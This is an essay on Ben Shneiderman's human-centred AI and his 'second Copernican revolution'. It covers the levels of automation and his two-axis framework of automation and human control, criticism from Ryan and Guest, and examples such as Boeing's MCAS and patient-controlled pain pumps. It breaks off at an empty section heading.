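# Human-centred design of AI systems: Shneiderman's second Copernican revolution and its use in industrial interaction design

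## Background: tools, agents and levels of automation

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and professor at the University of Maryland, uses the term human-centred AI (HCAI) for artificial intelligence that amplifies people's abilities while leaving them in control. He set out the idea in four papers in 2020 and called it a second Copernican revolution, by which he meant a change in what designers put at the centre of their work. Designers at the German firm Ergosign and the Kaiserslautern University of Applied Sciences later applied it in industrial projects on intensive care, driverless buses and software that predicts how people will use an interface.

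The idea grew out of human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. In *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman recalls that before he turned to HCI, he wrote enthusiastically about AI as an undergraduate in mathematics and physics. He then taught data processing at a community college, where he watched students struggle with things that seemed obvious to him. Later, at Indiana University, he worked with Richard Mayer, a young psychologist who trained him to run experiments on human subjects, and he began to measure how people performed with programming languages and tools.

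### The human-centred design cycle

Much of what HCI researchers learn reaches products through user experience (UX) design, in which professionals use research with users, prototypes and tests to shape what a product is like to use. The international standard ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), describes this process. It defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and by applying knowledge from ergonomics and usability research. "Usability" here means the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context. An interface that suits a young person downloading music on a phone may therefore be wrong for someone looking up company data on a handheld device. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it unchanged.

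Human-centred design involves four activities. Designers study the context of use, meaning who the users are, what they are trying to do and in what surroundings. They turn the needs they find into requirements. They produce design solutions, usually as prototypes ranging from paper sketches to working systems. Then they test the designs with users and return to any earlier step that the results call into question. One practical reason for repeating steps, according to ISO, is that nobody can specify every detail of an interaction at the start, partly because users express their needs better once they have a possible solution in front of them.

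ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never operate it. ISO's definition of human-centred design specifies a way of working, but not how much of a task the machine should take over. Shneiderman took a position on that question long before he wrote about AI.

### Direct manipulation

In the early 1980s most people who used a computer typed commands and had to remember the syntax. Shneiderman talked to users who loved their systems, and built a theory of interface design from the features those systems shared. *Direct Manipulation* (1983) presents the theory and is named after its central idea. The user sees the object of interest on the screen, acts on it physically by pointing or pressing a button, and sees the result at once. Actions are quick, small and reversible. Shneiderman's examples included the first full-screen text editors, the spreadsheet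 VisiCalc and video games, but his favourite was the car. To turn left, a driver rotates the wheel to the left and watches the scene change. He asked readers to imagine typing a command to turn left 30 degrees and then another to find out where the car was, and remarked that many office systems worked this way.

The method had a weakness, since interviews with enthusiasts cannot establish which feature caused their enthusiasm. Shneiderman also cited some firmer evidence, a study in which Roberts found that people finished editing tasks with full-screen editors in about half the time needed with line-by-line editors.

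By 1997, Shneiderman's list of the benefits of direct manipulation had grown: novices learn the basics from a short demonstration, occasional users remember what they learned, and error messages become rare. The most important benefit for his later work is psychological. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), he argued that users gain confidence because they initiate every action and can predict the response. He identified the rival approach as software that monitors its users, infers what they want and acts on that inference.

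### The debates with Pattie Maes

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory was the leading advocate of that rival approach. She and Shneiderman debated in public twice in early 1997, in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI 97, an HCI conference in Atlanta. ACM (1997), the computing society behind CHI, announced the second debate as a contest between intelligent software agents and direct manipulation.

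In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Maes defined a software agent by four properties. It is personalised, keeping a record of one user's habits and interests. It is proactive, and may act or make suggestions without being asked. It keeps running while the user does something else, and it adapts as the user's interests change. Her group had built several agents, including Letizia and Kasbah. Letizia followed the links on a web page and pointed out pages that matched the user's interests. Kasbah bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to sell a CD for $12, go no lower than $9, and hold out for a higher price until the two-month selling period was nearly over.

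Maes based her argument for agents on how computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, a computer held a limited number of files, each where its one user had put it. The web was vast, unstructured and constantly changing, and most of its new users had no training. Maes argued that people have to delegate when their load grows too great, and that a better interface would not remove this need. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want a mechanic to do it.

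Shneiderman, who spoke first, had made his case with demonstrations. One showed the records of 4,700 young offenders as points on a single screen, plotted by age and by the number of days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the display showed that many cases had taken longer. It also contained odd lines, which his team first took for a bug. They turned out to be groups of youths whom the police had arrested on the same day, in the same county, for possessing drugs. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns like that. The example supports his case for people who do not yet know what they are looking for. It is much less relevant to a task like Kasbah's, where the seller knows exactly what she wants and does not want to spend an afternoon on a ten-dollar sale.

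Shneiderman's deeper objection was that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer when something went wrong, though the fault lay with its programmers or operators. Maes agreed that people should answer for the agents they use, but she did not see why this problem was different for agents than for other software.

By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than its billing had suggested. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and do not replace it, that users must understand what an agent does, and that they must be able to bypass it. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point, accepting that adaptive algorithms could work "below the table", as they do in a car engine, provided that the controls the user sees stay predictable. They still disagreed about initiative, which Maes attributed partly to their choice of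 problems, since Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data and she designed for amateurs on the web.

A member of the audience then asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes replied that she had chosen tasks in which errors have minor consequences, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman said that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could help them.

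At the Atlanta debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the event, and almost every picture came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself, the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer. The digital camera later became one of his standard examples of a supertool, his word for a highly automated tool that a person directs.

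### Artificial intelligence or augmented intelligence

The argument was already old in 1997. Some computing researchers wanted to build machines that think, while others wanted to build machines that help people think, an approach called intelligence augmentation.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote one of the second tradition's founding texts, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that this was a sample of one. From it he drew a division of labour in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to improve the person and the equipment together,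 as one system. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts at the sweep of a stylus. Writing would become faster, but he cared more that writers who could rearrange a draft easily could hold a more tangled line of thought, and so take on harder problems.

Neither man's views fully match Shneiderman's. Licklider wrote of a partnership with the computer and compared it to thinking with a colleague, language that Shneiderman rejects. Licklider also expected the partnership to end. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its work, and guessed that cooperation might remain useful for 10 years or 500. In Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman rejected the idea that autonomous machines can exceed or replace human intelligence, creativity and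 responsibility. Progress in AI could prove him wrong about intelligence and creativity, but not about responsibility, because who answers for a decision does not depend on how clever the machine is.

Shneiderman (2020) argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers don't have to choose between the two traditions, because they can put AI algorithms inside interfaces that amplify what people do. To make that case, he had to address a widely used scale that seemed to rule out combining them.

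### Levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying remotely operated undersea robots. A fully autonomous robot was beyond the technology of the time, so they described the options in between. The result was a list of ten levels of automation, a single scale from full human control to full machine control:

- At level 1 the computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
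- At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options: a complete set, then a few, then one.
- At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 the computer acts automatically unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
- At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards: always, then only on request, then only if it so decides.
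- At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

The small change in definition from level 5 to level 6 makes a large difference in practice. If the person is distracted and does nothing, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system goes ahead.

The Society of Automotive Engineers adopted a similar scale for cars in 2014, with six levels. As Shneiderman summarises them, the driver does everything at level 0, and at level 1 the car can handle one function, such as steering. At level 2 the driver can take their hands off the wheel and their foot off the pedal at the same time. At level 3 the driver hands safety-critical functions to the car in certain conditions. A level 4 car performs all of those functions itself, but only in certain areas and weather. A level 5 car matches a human driver everywhere.

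Both scales have a single axis, so raising a system's level of automation lowers human control by the same amount. Neither scale can represent a machine that does more of the work and also gives its user finer control over the result. Shneiderman argues that designers came to mistake this feature of the scales for a fact about machines. A 2012 US Defense Science Board report had already judged the levels unproductive as a basis for planning research.

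Some of the problems with the list come from how people copied it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, found that the original in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report was a three-page table, with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, and arrows between them. The familiar version describes only the computer's part. Sheridan and Verplank had also limited their table to a single decision step, but later writers applied it to whole systems and teams. The two researchers also predicted that better automation would increase the need for good interaction between people and computers. In 2000, Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

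Johnson and colleagues found a flaw that would remain even in the full table. "Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine that can perform every part of a task, but starts only when a person asks and acts only with that person's approval, is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all autonomous in the second, so a single number cannot describe its autonomy. To address this, Shneiderman put automation and human control on separate axes in 2020. He disagreed with Johnson and colleagues' wider aim of making machines behave more like teammates.

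In the first edition of his textbook *Designing the User Interface* (1986), Shneiderman had himself written of balancing automation and human control, and a figure placed the two at opposite ends of a single line. By the sixth edition, in 2016, the phrase had become "Ensuring human control while increasing automation". His lecture slides *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021) show the two wordings side by side.

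### The publications on human-centred AI

The two-axis chart appeared in a draft that Shneiderman dated 23 February 2020, and the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* published the paper in March. In "Design lessons from AI's two grand goals", which followed in June, he separated the scientific goal of emulating people from the engineering goal of building useful applications, and argued that designers make mistakes when they apply lessons from the first to the second.

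Two more papers followed in the autumn. "Bridging the gap between ethics and practice" made fifteen recommendations to software teams, managers and outside overseers. "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three fresh ideas" brought the separate arguments together for HCI researchers and made the Copernican comparison. Shneiderman's project page, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists this paper as "A second Copernican Revolution" and dates it September, while his slides date it October. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology, written for policymakers as well as researchers, came out in early 2021. Oxford University Press published the book, *Human-Centered AI*, in February 2022. It greatly expands the papers, with a part each on the two-axis framework, the metaphors that guide designers, and governance.

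## What the second Copernican revolution puts at the centre

In "Three fresh ideas", Shneiderman used the Copernican comparison to argue against the current emphasis on algorithms and AI methods. Just as Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the known universe in place of the Earth, Shneiderman wanted designers to put the person at the centre in place of the algorithm.

The paper's three ideas, on human control, tools that empower people, and oversight, all start from that change of centre. Shneiderman offered them as a "reframe" that could restart discussions about design, and he expected other researchers to challenge and test them.

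### From humans in the loop to AI in the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and adjusts to the result. Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a person carries out one of its steps. In machine learning, people may label the examples that a model learns from, check its predictions and correct its mistakes. In a working system, a person may have to approve an action before the machine takes it. In both cases, the algorithm is at the centre and the person performs a step in its cycle.

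Shneiderman's second Copernican revolution puts humans at the centre in place of AI. *Exercises in Human-Centered AI*, the paper by Wallach, Flohr and colleagues on the Ergosign and Kaiserslautern projects, summarises his suggestion as putting AI in the loop around humans, with a focus on what users need. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) applies the same idea to the specialists who compile technical glossaries, and describes AI in the loop as a supporting component that stays subordinate to human direction.

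Shneiderman objects to the attitude behind the older phrase "human in the loop". In Issues in Science and Technology he wrote that it often implies "a grudging acceptance of human control panels", because people who want a complete and perfect system resist the idea that anyone should need to intervene. He proposed a bumper sticker to replace it: "Humans in the group; computers in the loop." The first half refers to the supervisors, colleagues and staff whom people work with and whose respect they want. A designer who pictures one operator facing one machine leaves out most of these relationships. The second half gives the computer a supporting role.

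Shneiderman's example is Meals on Wheels, a programme that delivers prepared meals to older and disabled people. The person who brings the food may also carry it in, check on the recipient and clear the table. Many recipients value the company as much as the meal. Shneiderman would leave the visit to people and use AI to match deliverers with recipients by interests and personality, and to plan efficient routes.

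Others have not kept to Shneiderman's wording or its meaning. *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*, from HCI International, a conference series that promotes his work, sums up his position as a call to embrace the "human in the loop" approach, the phrase he wanted to replace. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2025) predicts "AI-in-the-loop" policies that will help "very fallible humans" to think more safely. He also speaks of a second Copernican revolution, but he means the discovery that humans are not at the centre of the thinking world. People can attach either phrase to almost any system, so a design team has to show the reversal in what it does.

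### What a design team does differently

Angelique Taylor, who designs hospital robots at Cornell Tech, reviewed Shneiderman's book in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (Taylor, 2022). She writes that a human-centred team starts by asking how useful and interpretable a system is for its users, whereas a technology-focused team starts with what the system is capable of. The order matters because early answers limit later ones. A team that starts with a capability then looks for somewhere to use it, and by the time users see the result, there may be little left to change except the screens.

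Shneiderman suggests that conventional AI might lead to a home robot that clears an older person's dinner table and loads the dishwasher in the kitchen. He would rather build a small dishwasher into the table or beside it, so that the person can slide the plates in. He argues that this enhances self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can accomplish what they set out to do, and that the robot erodes it. In this example, starting with the person removes the need for AI. But the comparison is his own judgement. Someone who can no longer grip a plate might prefer the robot, and Shneiderman's method would require him to ask them.

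Human-centred design involves studying people. Shneiderman's research combined laboratory experiments, observation of people in their usual surroundings, usability tests, and repeated weeks-long case studies of users doing their own work. Taylor's team interviews nurses and doctors, works out how a robot would fit into a ward that has never had one, and considers how it would affect the whole healthcare team's workload. A programmer could train an accurate model on the hospital's records without meeting any of these people.

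The ISO standard already calls for research like this on any interactive system. On his project page, Shneiderman accordingly describes HCAI as combining AI algorithms with UX design methods.

The measures of success change too. Developers of algorithms usually report speed and accuracy. Shneiderman wants researchers to assess human performance as well, and usability in ISO's sense also covers satisfaction. Suppose that a model reads scans more accurately than doctors do but gives no reasons, and that the doctors overrule it mostly when it is right. Patients then gain nothing from the model's accuracy, and only a test of doctors working with the model would reveal the problem. In slides for a talk, Shneiderman (2019) had already listed design habits he wanted to change, including insufficient feedback, hidden features and missing audit trails, none of which lowers an accuracy score.

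All this takes money and time. Taylor points out that the approach needs engineers, designers, policymakers and business leaders, and that private companies may not have the time these groups need to build working relationships. She also wishes Shneiderman had said more about how to involve users beyond interviewing them. Her suggestions include storyboards, design fiction and "futureproofing", a way of planning to limit the harm that future events might do.

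### Rationalists and empiricists

In Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman argues that algorithms came to occupy the centre because AI researchers inherited the rationalist side of an old dispute with empiricists about knowledge. He names Aristotle as the leading rationalist and Leonardo da Vinci as the leading empiricist. Rationalists, in his account, trust logic, formal methods and firm categories, and can work without leaving the laboratory. Empiricists expect the world to be messier than that, so they go out and observe it, as Leonardo did when he watched birds fly and water flow.

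Shneiderman's modern pair are the statisticians Ronald Fisher and John Tukey. Shneiderman blames Fisher's rejection of early evidence that smoking was dangerous on his rigid commitment to statistics. Tukey, by contrast, plotted his data so that analysts could see errors and patterns nobody had thought to look for, much as Shneiderman did with his display of data on young offenders.

Shneiderman's main example of rationalism going wrong is Google Flu Trends. Google began the project in 2008 to predict flu outbreaks from searches for things such as tissues and flu medicines, since people who fall ill look for remedies. The predictions worked for a while, but then people began to use search engines in new ways, and Google revised its search algorithms in response. Searches no longer matched illness as they had before, and the predictions failed so embarrassingly that Google shut the project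 down.

The case is good evidence that a model can depend on user habits its builders are not monitoring. Someone who kept studying how people searched might have noticed the change. The case is weaker evidence for human-centred design, because nobody built a human-centred flu predictor for comparison. Engineers might have dealt with the change by regularly retraining the model on fresh reports of illness, without interviewing anyone.

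Shneiderman's labels also cause some confusion. Philosophers generally use "empiricism" for the view that knowledge comes from experience, so a program that learned from records of millions of searches looks empiricist. Shneiderman puts machine learning on the other side because he thinks its practitioners treasure elegant algorithms and believe that enough data can replace experts who understand causes. He wants to distinguish studying people from studying the records they leave behind.

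ZDNET's reviewer illustrates the contrast with two household products. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, cleans carpets without user input, while a digital camera helps amateurs take better photographs and still leaves them many choices. The reviewer uses the Roomba as the example of rationalism, while granting that people love it. Taylor, however, lists robot vacuums among the simple, popular tools that Shneiderman recommends as models. Both can be right, because designers can start from what people want, in this case a clean carpet, and build a machine that needs almost no input from them. Shneiderman therefore needs a separate argument for how much control people should have, since starting with people does not settle that question.

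### Ryan's objections

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, still uses the Copernican comparison to introduce Shneiderman's philosophy. The comparison has also drawn sharp criticism. In a paper in the journal AI & Society, Mark Ryan draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault to criticise human-centred AI. In his abstract, which Foucault News (2025) reprints, he grants that the idea sounds appealing but calls its assumptions "deeply problematic".

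Ryan first objects that Shneiderman's metaphor is backwards. Writers have usually taken Copernicus to have taught humanity that it is not at the centre of things, but Shneiderman invokes him to put humanity back there. Ryan acknowledges that Shneiderman himself calls the metaphor extreme, and that at least one scholar disputes the usual reading of Copernicus.

Judging from his writings, Shneiderman could drop the analogy with Copernicus and lose very little. He asks teams to find out what people are trying to do, then work out what help they need, and only then choose an algorithm. Whether this advice is good does not depend on the analogy or on any belief about humanity's importance in the universe.

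The reply does not answer one part of Ryan's complaint. A procedure that begins with human needs gives designers no reason to consider animals or the environment unless people care about them. Ryan points out that only five of the 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues analysed in 2019 mentioned sentient creatures, the planet or the environment. He suggests that a better Copernican revolution would take other species into account.

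Ryan also doubts that there was anything to overturn. He searched the web for people who describe their approach to AI as machine-centred and found only articles about human-centred AI. He concludes that advocates of human-centred AI invented the approach they oppose. Following Foucault, he adds that humans have already been at the centre since around 1800, when they became both the investigators and the main object of scientific study.

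The second argument confuses two meanings of "centre": the people a system studies and the people it is meant to serve. Google Flu Trends had people at its centre in the sense that it used their searches as data, but those people had no say in its design. A company can study its customers closely in order to sell them things they do not need. Shneiderman's complaint is about whose purposes come first, and Foucault's history of the sciences does not rebut it.

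A team can work in a machine-centred order without calling it that, so it matters little that nobody accepts the label. San Martín reports an example from translation, where Briva-Iglesias observed in 2024 that the industry has often developed its tools first and then trained translators to adapt to them. Jiménez-Crespo surveyed 50 translators working in the United States, who expected to lose control over how AI enters their work. They attributed this to the agencies and clients who impose the tools, not to AI itself. The survey was small and recorded expectations, not outcomes, but it describes the order of events that Shneiderman objects to. It also traces much of the trouble to the software's buyers, whom an interface designer may never meet.

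Ryan's point is stronger if it is about how common this order is. Shneiderman claims that the rationalist viewpoint dominates the AI community, and supports this with examples of failure. The examples show that algorithm-first design happens and can end badly, but not that it is the norm. A survey of how teams begin their projects would be better evidence.

The most damaging objection is Ryan's argument that calling some values more "human" than others requires an account of human nature, and such accounts have changed over time. Some have served to exclude people, as when groups that defined themselves as fully human described others as less than human and treated them accordingly.

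Shneiderman can partly answer this difficulty by appealing to an order of decisions. A team that interviews nurses can learn that an alarm goes off too often without a theory of human nature. But the difficulty returns when people want different things. Translators want control over their tools, while their clients want cheaper translations. Both groups are human, so the instruction to put humans at the centre does not settle whose wishes should come first. Shneiderman's principle, "start with the users", favours the translators, but it needs an argument for putting users before customers, and the appeal to humanity does not provide one.

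Ryan also worries that people who decline to merge with machines will come to seem less than fully human. He drew his account of the movement from 20 texts, selected from 334 search results, and several of their authors hope for a symbiosis of human and artificial intelligence. The worry hardly applies to Shneiderman, who wants tools that remain distinct from the people using them. Ryan also finds it odd to fight bias by adding human control, since biased human data and human choices produced the bias. This is less paradoxical than it looks, because the person who checks a system need not be the one who built it, though the checker may share the builder's prejudices.

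Ryan's last criticism is that a company can endorse the idea of being "human-centred" without showing how it acts on it, which he calls "human-washing". Reading the revolution as an order of decisions makes a company's claim to be human-centred easier to check, because one can ask which users it studied and whether it did so before or after it chose the technology.

### A broader view of the human

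Braun and Meacham (2024), in *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, share Ryan's dissatisfaction with the "human" in human-centred AI but want to keep the idea and broaden it. They draw on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's concept of the "inhuman" for three dimensions that they want the discussion to include: performativity, vulnerability and novelty. They connect these to social recognition and epistemic injustice, the wrong done to people when others fail to take them seriously as sources of knowledge.

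Vulnerability bears most directly on Shneiderman's view. He writes that people seek to be masters of their own lives, and most of his examples feature someone capable who wants a better tool. The older person with the dishwasher does not always fit this description. She may want mastery on some days and help on others, and a designer who assumes she wants mastery will misread her on the days she wants help. Designers could discover this with Shneiderman's research methods, but his description of what people want makes it easier to overlook.

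### Whether AI displaces, replaces or enhances cognition

Olivia Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, starts from the opposite end. A cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, she argues that AI cannot help being centred on humans. She defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to perform some part of human cognitive labour. The definition is deliberately broad and takes in the abacus and the alarm clock. If every such relationship already involves human thought, "human-centred" does not mark off one kind of AI from another. The useful question is what the artefact does to the thinking of the people involved, and Guest distinguishes three answers:

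- Enhancement is beneficial, and people gain skill. An abacus does nothing without a trained user, and learning to use one improves mental arithmetic.
- Replacement is neutral, and leaves people's abilities as they were. An adult who already knows arithmetic loses little by using a calculator.
- Displacement is harmful, because people lose a skill or never acquire it. A child who uses a calculator before learning to add may never learn properly, which is why primary schools forbid it.

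The calculator appears twice in the list, which is the strength of Guest's scheme. The same device can harm one person and not another, so nobody can classify it from the device alone. She agrees with Shneiderman about the camera, which leaves our eyesight unharmed, helps us remember, and depends on the photographer to frame the picture.

The scheme also exposes a gap in the measures that Shneiderman recommends. Children who use their calculators in a test will perform very well, and would probably report higher satisfaction too. To detect displacement, a researcher would have to test them again without the calculators. A team that wants to show that its system amplifies people's abilities therefore needs to measure what they can do both with and without it.

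Guest does not always apply her categories consistently. She calls the numerate adult's calculator a probable enhancement at one point and a replacement at another. Her treatment of the alarm clock raises a larger difficulty. Before people owned alarm clocks, some paid a "knocker-upper" to wake them. A 1931 photograph shows one, Mary Smith, waking dockers in Limehouse, London, with a peashooter. The alarm clock automated her whole trade, yet Guest classes it as a neutral replacement, while she classes the electronic computer as displacement, partly because it pushed out the women who had done calculations by hand. The alarm clock took away the knocker-uppers' living without harming the dockers, so Guest, like Shneiderman, has to decide whose interests count before she can classify a technology.

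She classes essay-writing with a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, as displacement, along with image generators and chatbots that people use for company. Her own example of the calculator suggests that the answer depends on who is using the tool. San Martín describes specialists who use a language model to draft the definition of a technical term and then correct the draft before publishing it. These specialists could have written the definition themselves and can spot fabrications in the draft, so they resemble the numerate adult more than the child. A student who hands in the model's essay is in the child's position. Specialists who stop writing definitions may lose these abilities over the years, and only repeated tests would show whether that happens.

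Guest's most serious challenge to the new diagram is that it leaves out the workers behind AI. In the late eighteenth century, audiences watched a machine called the Mechanical Turk play chess, unaware that a person was hiding in the cabinet. Amazon took the name for a platform where people earn small sums for tasks that computers cannot easily do. Guest argues that the workers behind modern AI are hidden in the same way. Many of them, often in poor countries and on bad terms, label data and refine the output of chatbots, while users believe the machine did all the work.

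These workers are literally humans in the loop, and they remain so when Shneiderman puts AI in the loop around its users. Because they do not use the product, a team could ask his first question, study every user and measure their satisfaction without learning that the workers exist. ISO prefers the term "human-centred" to "user-centred", and the broader term includes these workers. A design team that took that term seriously would have to study their working conditions too.

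## Separating human control from automation

The two-dimensional framework scores each design separately on automation (the horizontal axis) and human control (the vertical axis), whereas the ten levels gave it a single score. Designs that score high on both are in the top right corner. Shneiderman calls that corner the goal "often, but not always", and he accepts other positions on the chart for many devices.

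### The four quadrants

Clocks and mousetraps score low on both human control and automation. A mousetrap does one thing when something touches it, and its owner cannot control it once it is set. Shneiderman puts land mines in the same quadrant, so simple devices can still be dangerous.

Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons combine high automation with low human control. All of them have to act faster than a person could. Nobody can correct an airbag while it inflates, so people have to design such devices carefully, test them extensively and monitor them in use. The quadrant also includes well-understood tasks such as changing gear, where the driver might have time to intervene but rarely needs to.

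Some later writers are stricter about human control. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, argues that people must keep ultimate authority over the AI systems they work with. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would let AI decide alone on low-risk tasks, make supervised proposals on moderate-risk ones, and play only a supporting role in high-risk ones. A rule based only on risk works poorly for the pacemaker, because the stakes are very high but no patient could usefully approve each heartbeat. Shneiderman's version works better here because it also depends on how much time is available.

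Playing the piano and riding a bicycle combine high human control with low automation. Shneiderman adds baking and playing with children. People do these things partly for the pleasure of getting better at them, and a machine that took over would take away that pleasure. They may still want a computer to help them train or review their performance.

The last quadrant, high on both axes, contains the digital camera and the lift. A passenger presses a button, which lights up, and watches a display showing where the lift is. Algorithms position several lifts according to the time of day and the number of passengers, safety systems prevent a fall even if a cable breaks, and firefighters have controls that override the normal ones. Shneiderman thinks that complex, poorly understood tasks need designs in this quadrant, and that computers can take over more of a task once its surroundings become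 as standardised as a lift shaft.

The lift also shows what Shneiderman counts as high control. Passengers choose little besides the floor, so lifts qualify only if control means that people can get the result they want and can tell what the machine is doing in the meantime. They would not qualify if control meant the number of things a person can adjust.

### Excessive automation and excessive human control

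Shneiderman marks two danger zones at the edges of the chart, one for excessive automation and one for excessive human control. His main example of the first is MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. According to Fortune (2020), Boeing designed it to make the MAX feel to pilots exactly like the previous generation of 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too far. In both fatal crashes that sensor failed, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly.

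The pilots were poorly equipped to respond. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* reports that Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manuals and tried to persuade regulators not to require simulator training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed the omission. Boeing requested it just hours after the FAA approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds, according to the congressional investigation that AirInsight quotes. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS. Yet in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation.

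"Excessive automation" is a loose description of the problem with MCAS. The system did one narrow job, and an airbag also acts without human approval. Unlike an airbag, though, MCAS depended on one sensor, acted repeatedly, and was unknown to the people who had to deal with it. The FAA told Boeing to feed MCAS data from two sensors, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports, and Boeing agreed to support simulator training. These changes kept the automation but made it more reliable and gave pilots a better chance of controlling it, so the repaired aircraft belongs higher on the chart's human control axis but hardly lower on its automation axis.

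The 2016 Tesla crash is harder to place. On 7 May that year, Joshua Brown died when his Model S hit a lorry crossing its lane near Williston, Florida. He had set Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to 74 miles an hour. EHS Today (2017) reported that his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes Autopilot was on. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path, so the car neither warned him nor braked. It named two probable causes, the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

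Shneiderman cites the agency's report for a warning against introducing automation "because we can". The phrase comes from a concurring statement by one board member, Christopher Hart, not from the Board's findings. The Board found that Autopilot judged whether drivers were paying attention by the force they applied to the steering wheel, although a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It advised manufacturers to add safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

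That advice would have taken a choice away from the driver. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt complained that the system "gave far too much leeway" to Brown to divert his attention, Good Morning America reported. The car did too much for someone who was supposed to be watching it, and also let him use Autopilot on a road where it couldn't operate safely. The crash therefore belongs in both danger zones, and limiting the driver's control was part of the remedy for excessive automation.

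Shneiderman's usual remedy for excessive human control is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action unless conditions make it safe. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test for alcohol. A jet's reverse thrusters engage only after a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven stays locked while its temperature is above 600°F (about 315°C). Software can similarly reject inputs outside a permitted range. A good interlock removes an option that the person would hardly ever want at that moment, but some are merely irritating, such as one that keeps locking a car's doors.

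### Four designs for pain relief

Shneiderman works through the chart with machines that give painkillers to patients after surgery, or to people with severe cancer. He sketches a design for each quadrant:

- **Low automation, low control:** A morphine drip delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals, whether the patient is in agony or asleep.
- **High automation, low control:** A dispenser chooses each dose, taking account of the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from sensors on the body. None of these measures how much pain the patient feels.
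- **Low automation, high control:** The patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. An interlock then disables the trigger for 6 to 10 minutes, which allows about ten doses an hour at most with the shortest lockout and six with the longest. A second limit caps the total over a period of one to four hours.
- **High automation, high control:** The patient still squeezes a trigger for more, but sensors and machine learning set a dose to suit the patient and the illness. The pump explains why it has to limit the drug. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with faults and power cuts, and use the records to improve the next model.

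Patient-triggered pumps are already in use, while the fourth design is a proposal. Shneiderman cites evidence that the pumps are safe and effective when hospitals manage them well, though young and old patients can have problems with them.

The design with a trigger improves on the automatic dispenser because the trigger gives the pump information that no sensor can supply. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, make the same point more generally. In their model, a machine contributes data and a person contributes information such as context and intentions, and the joint task starts badly if either is missing. In emergency care, for example, an algorithm can predict from health records what treatment a patient will need, while the staff know that a patient who doesn't speak the language will need extra help.

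The fourth design seems to give the patient less control than the patient-triggered pump, though the loss may be sensible. With the patient-triggered pump, the patient controls the dosing within limits, whereas in the fourth design the patient requests a dose and the machine sets its size. Shneiderman can still score the fourth design high on control, but only by counting the patient's better understanding of the pump and the supervision by hospital staff. His vertical axis combines the control of different people. He does the same when he imagines the cars of 2040, with regional centres supervising thousands of vehicles while drivers have less to do. A designer who used the chart to compare the two pumps would need a separate score for each person.

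### A camera taken apart

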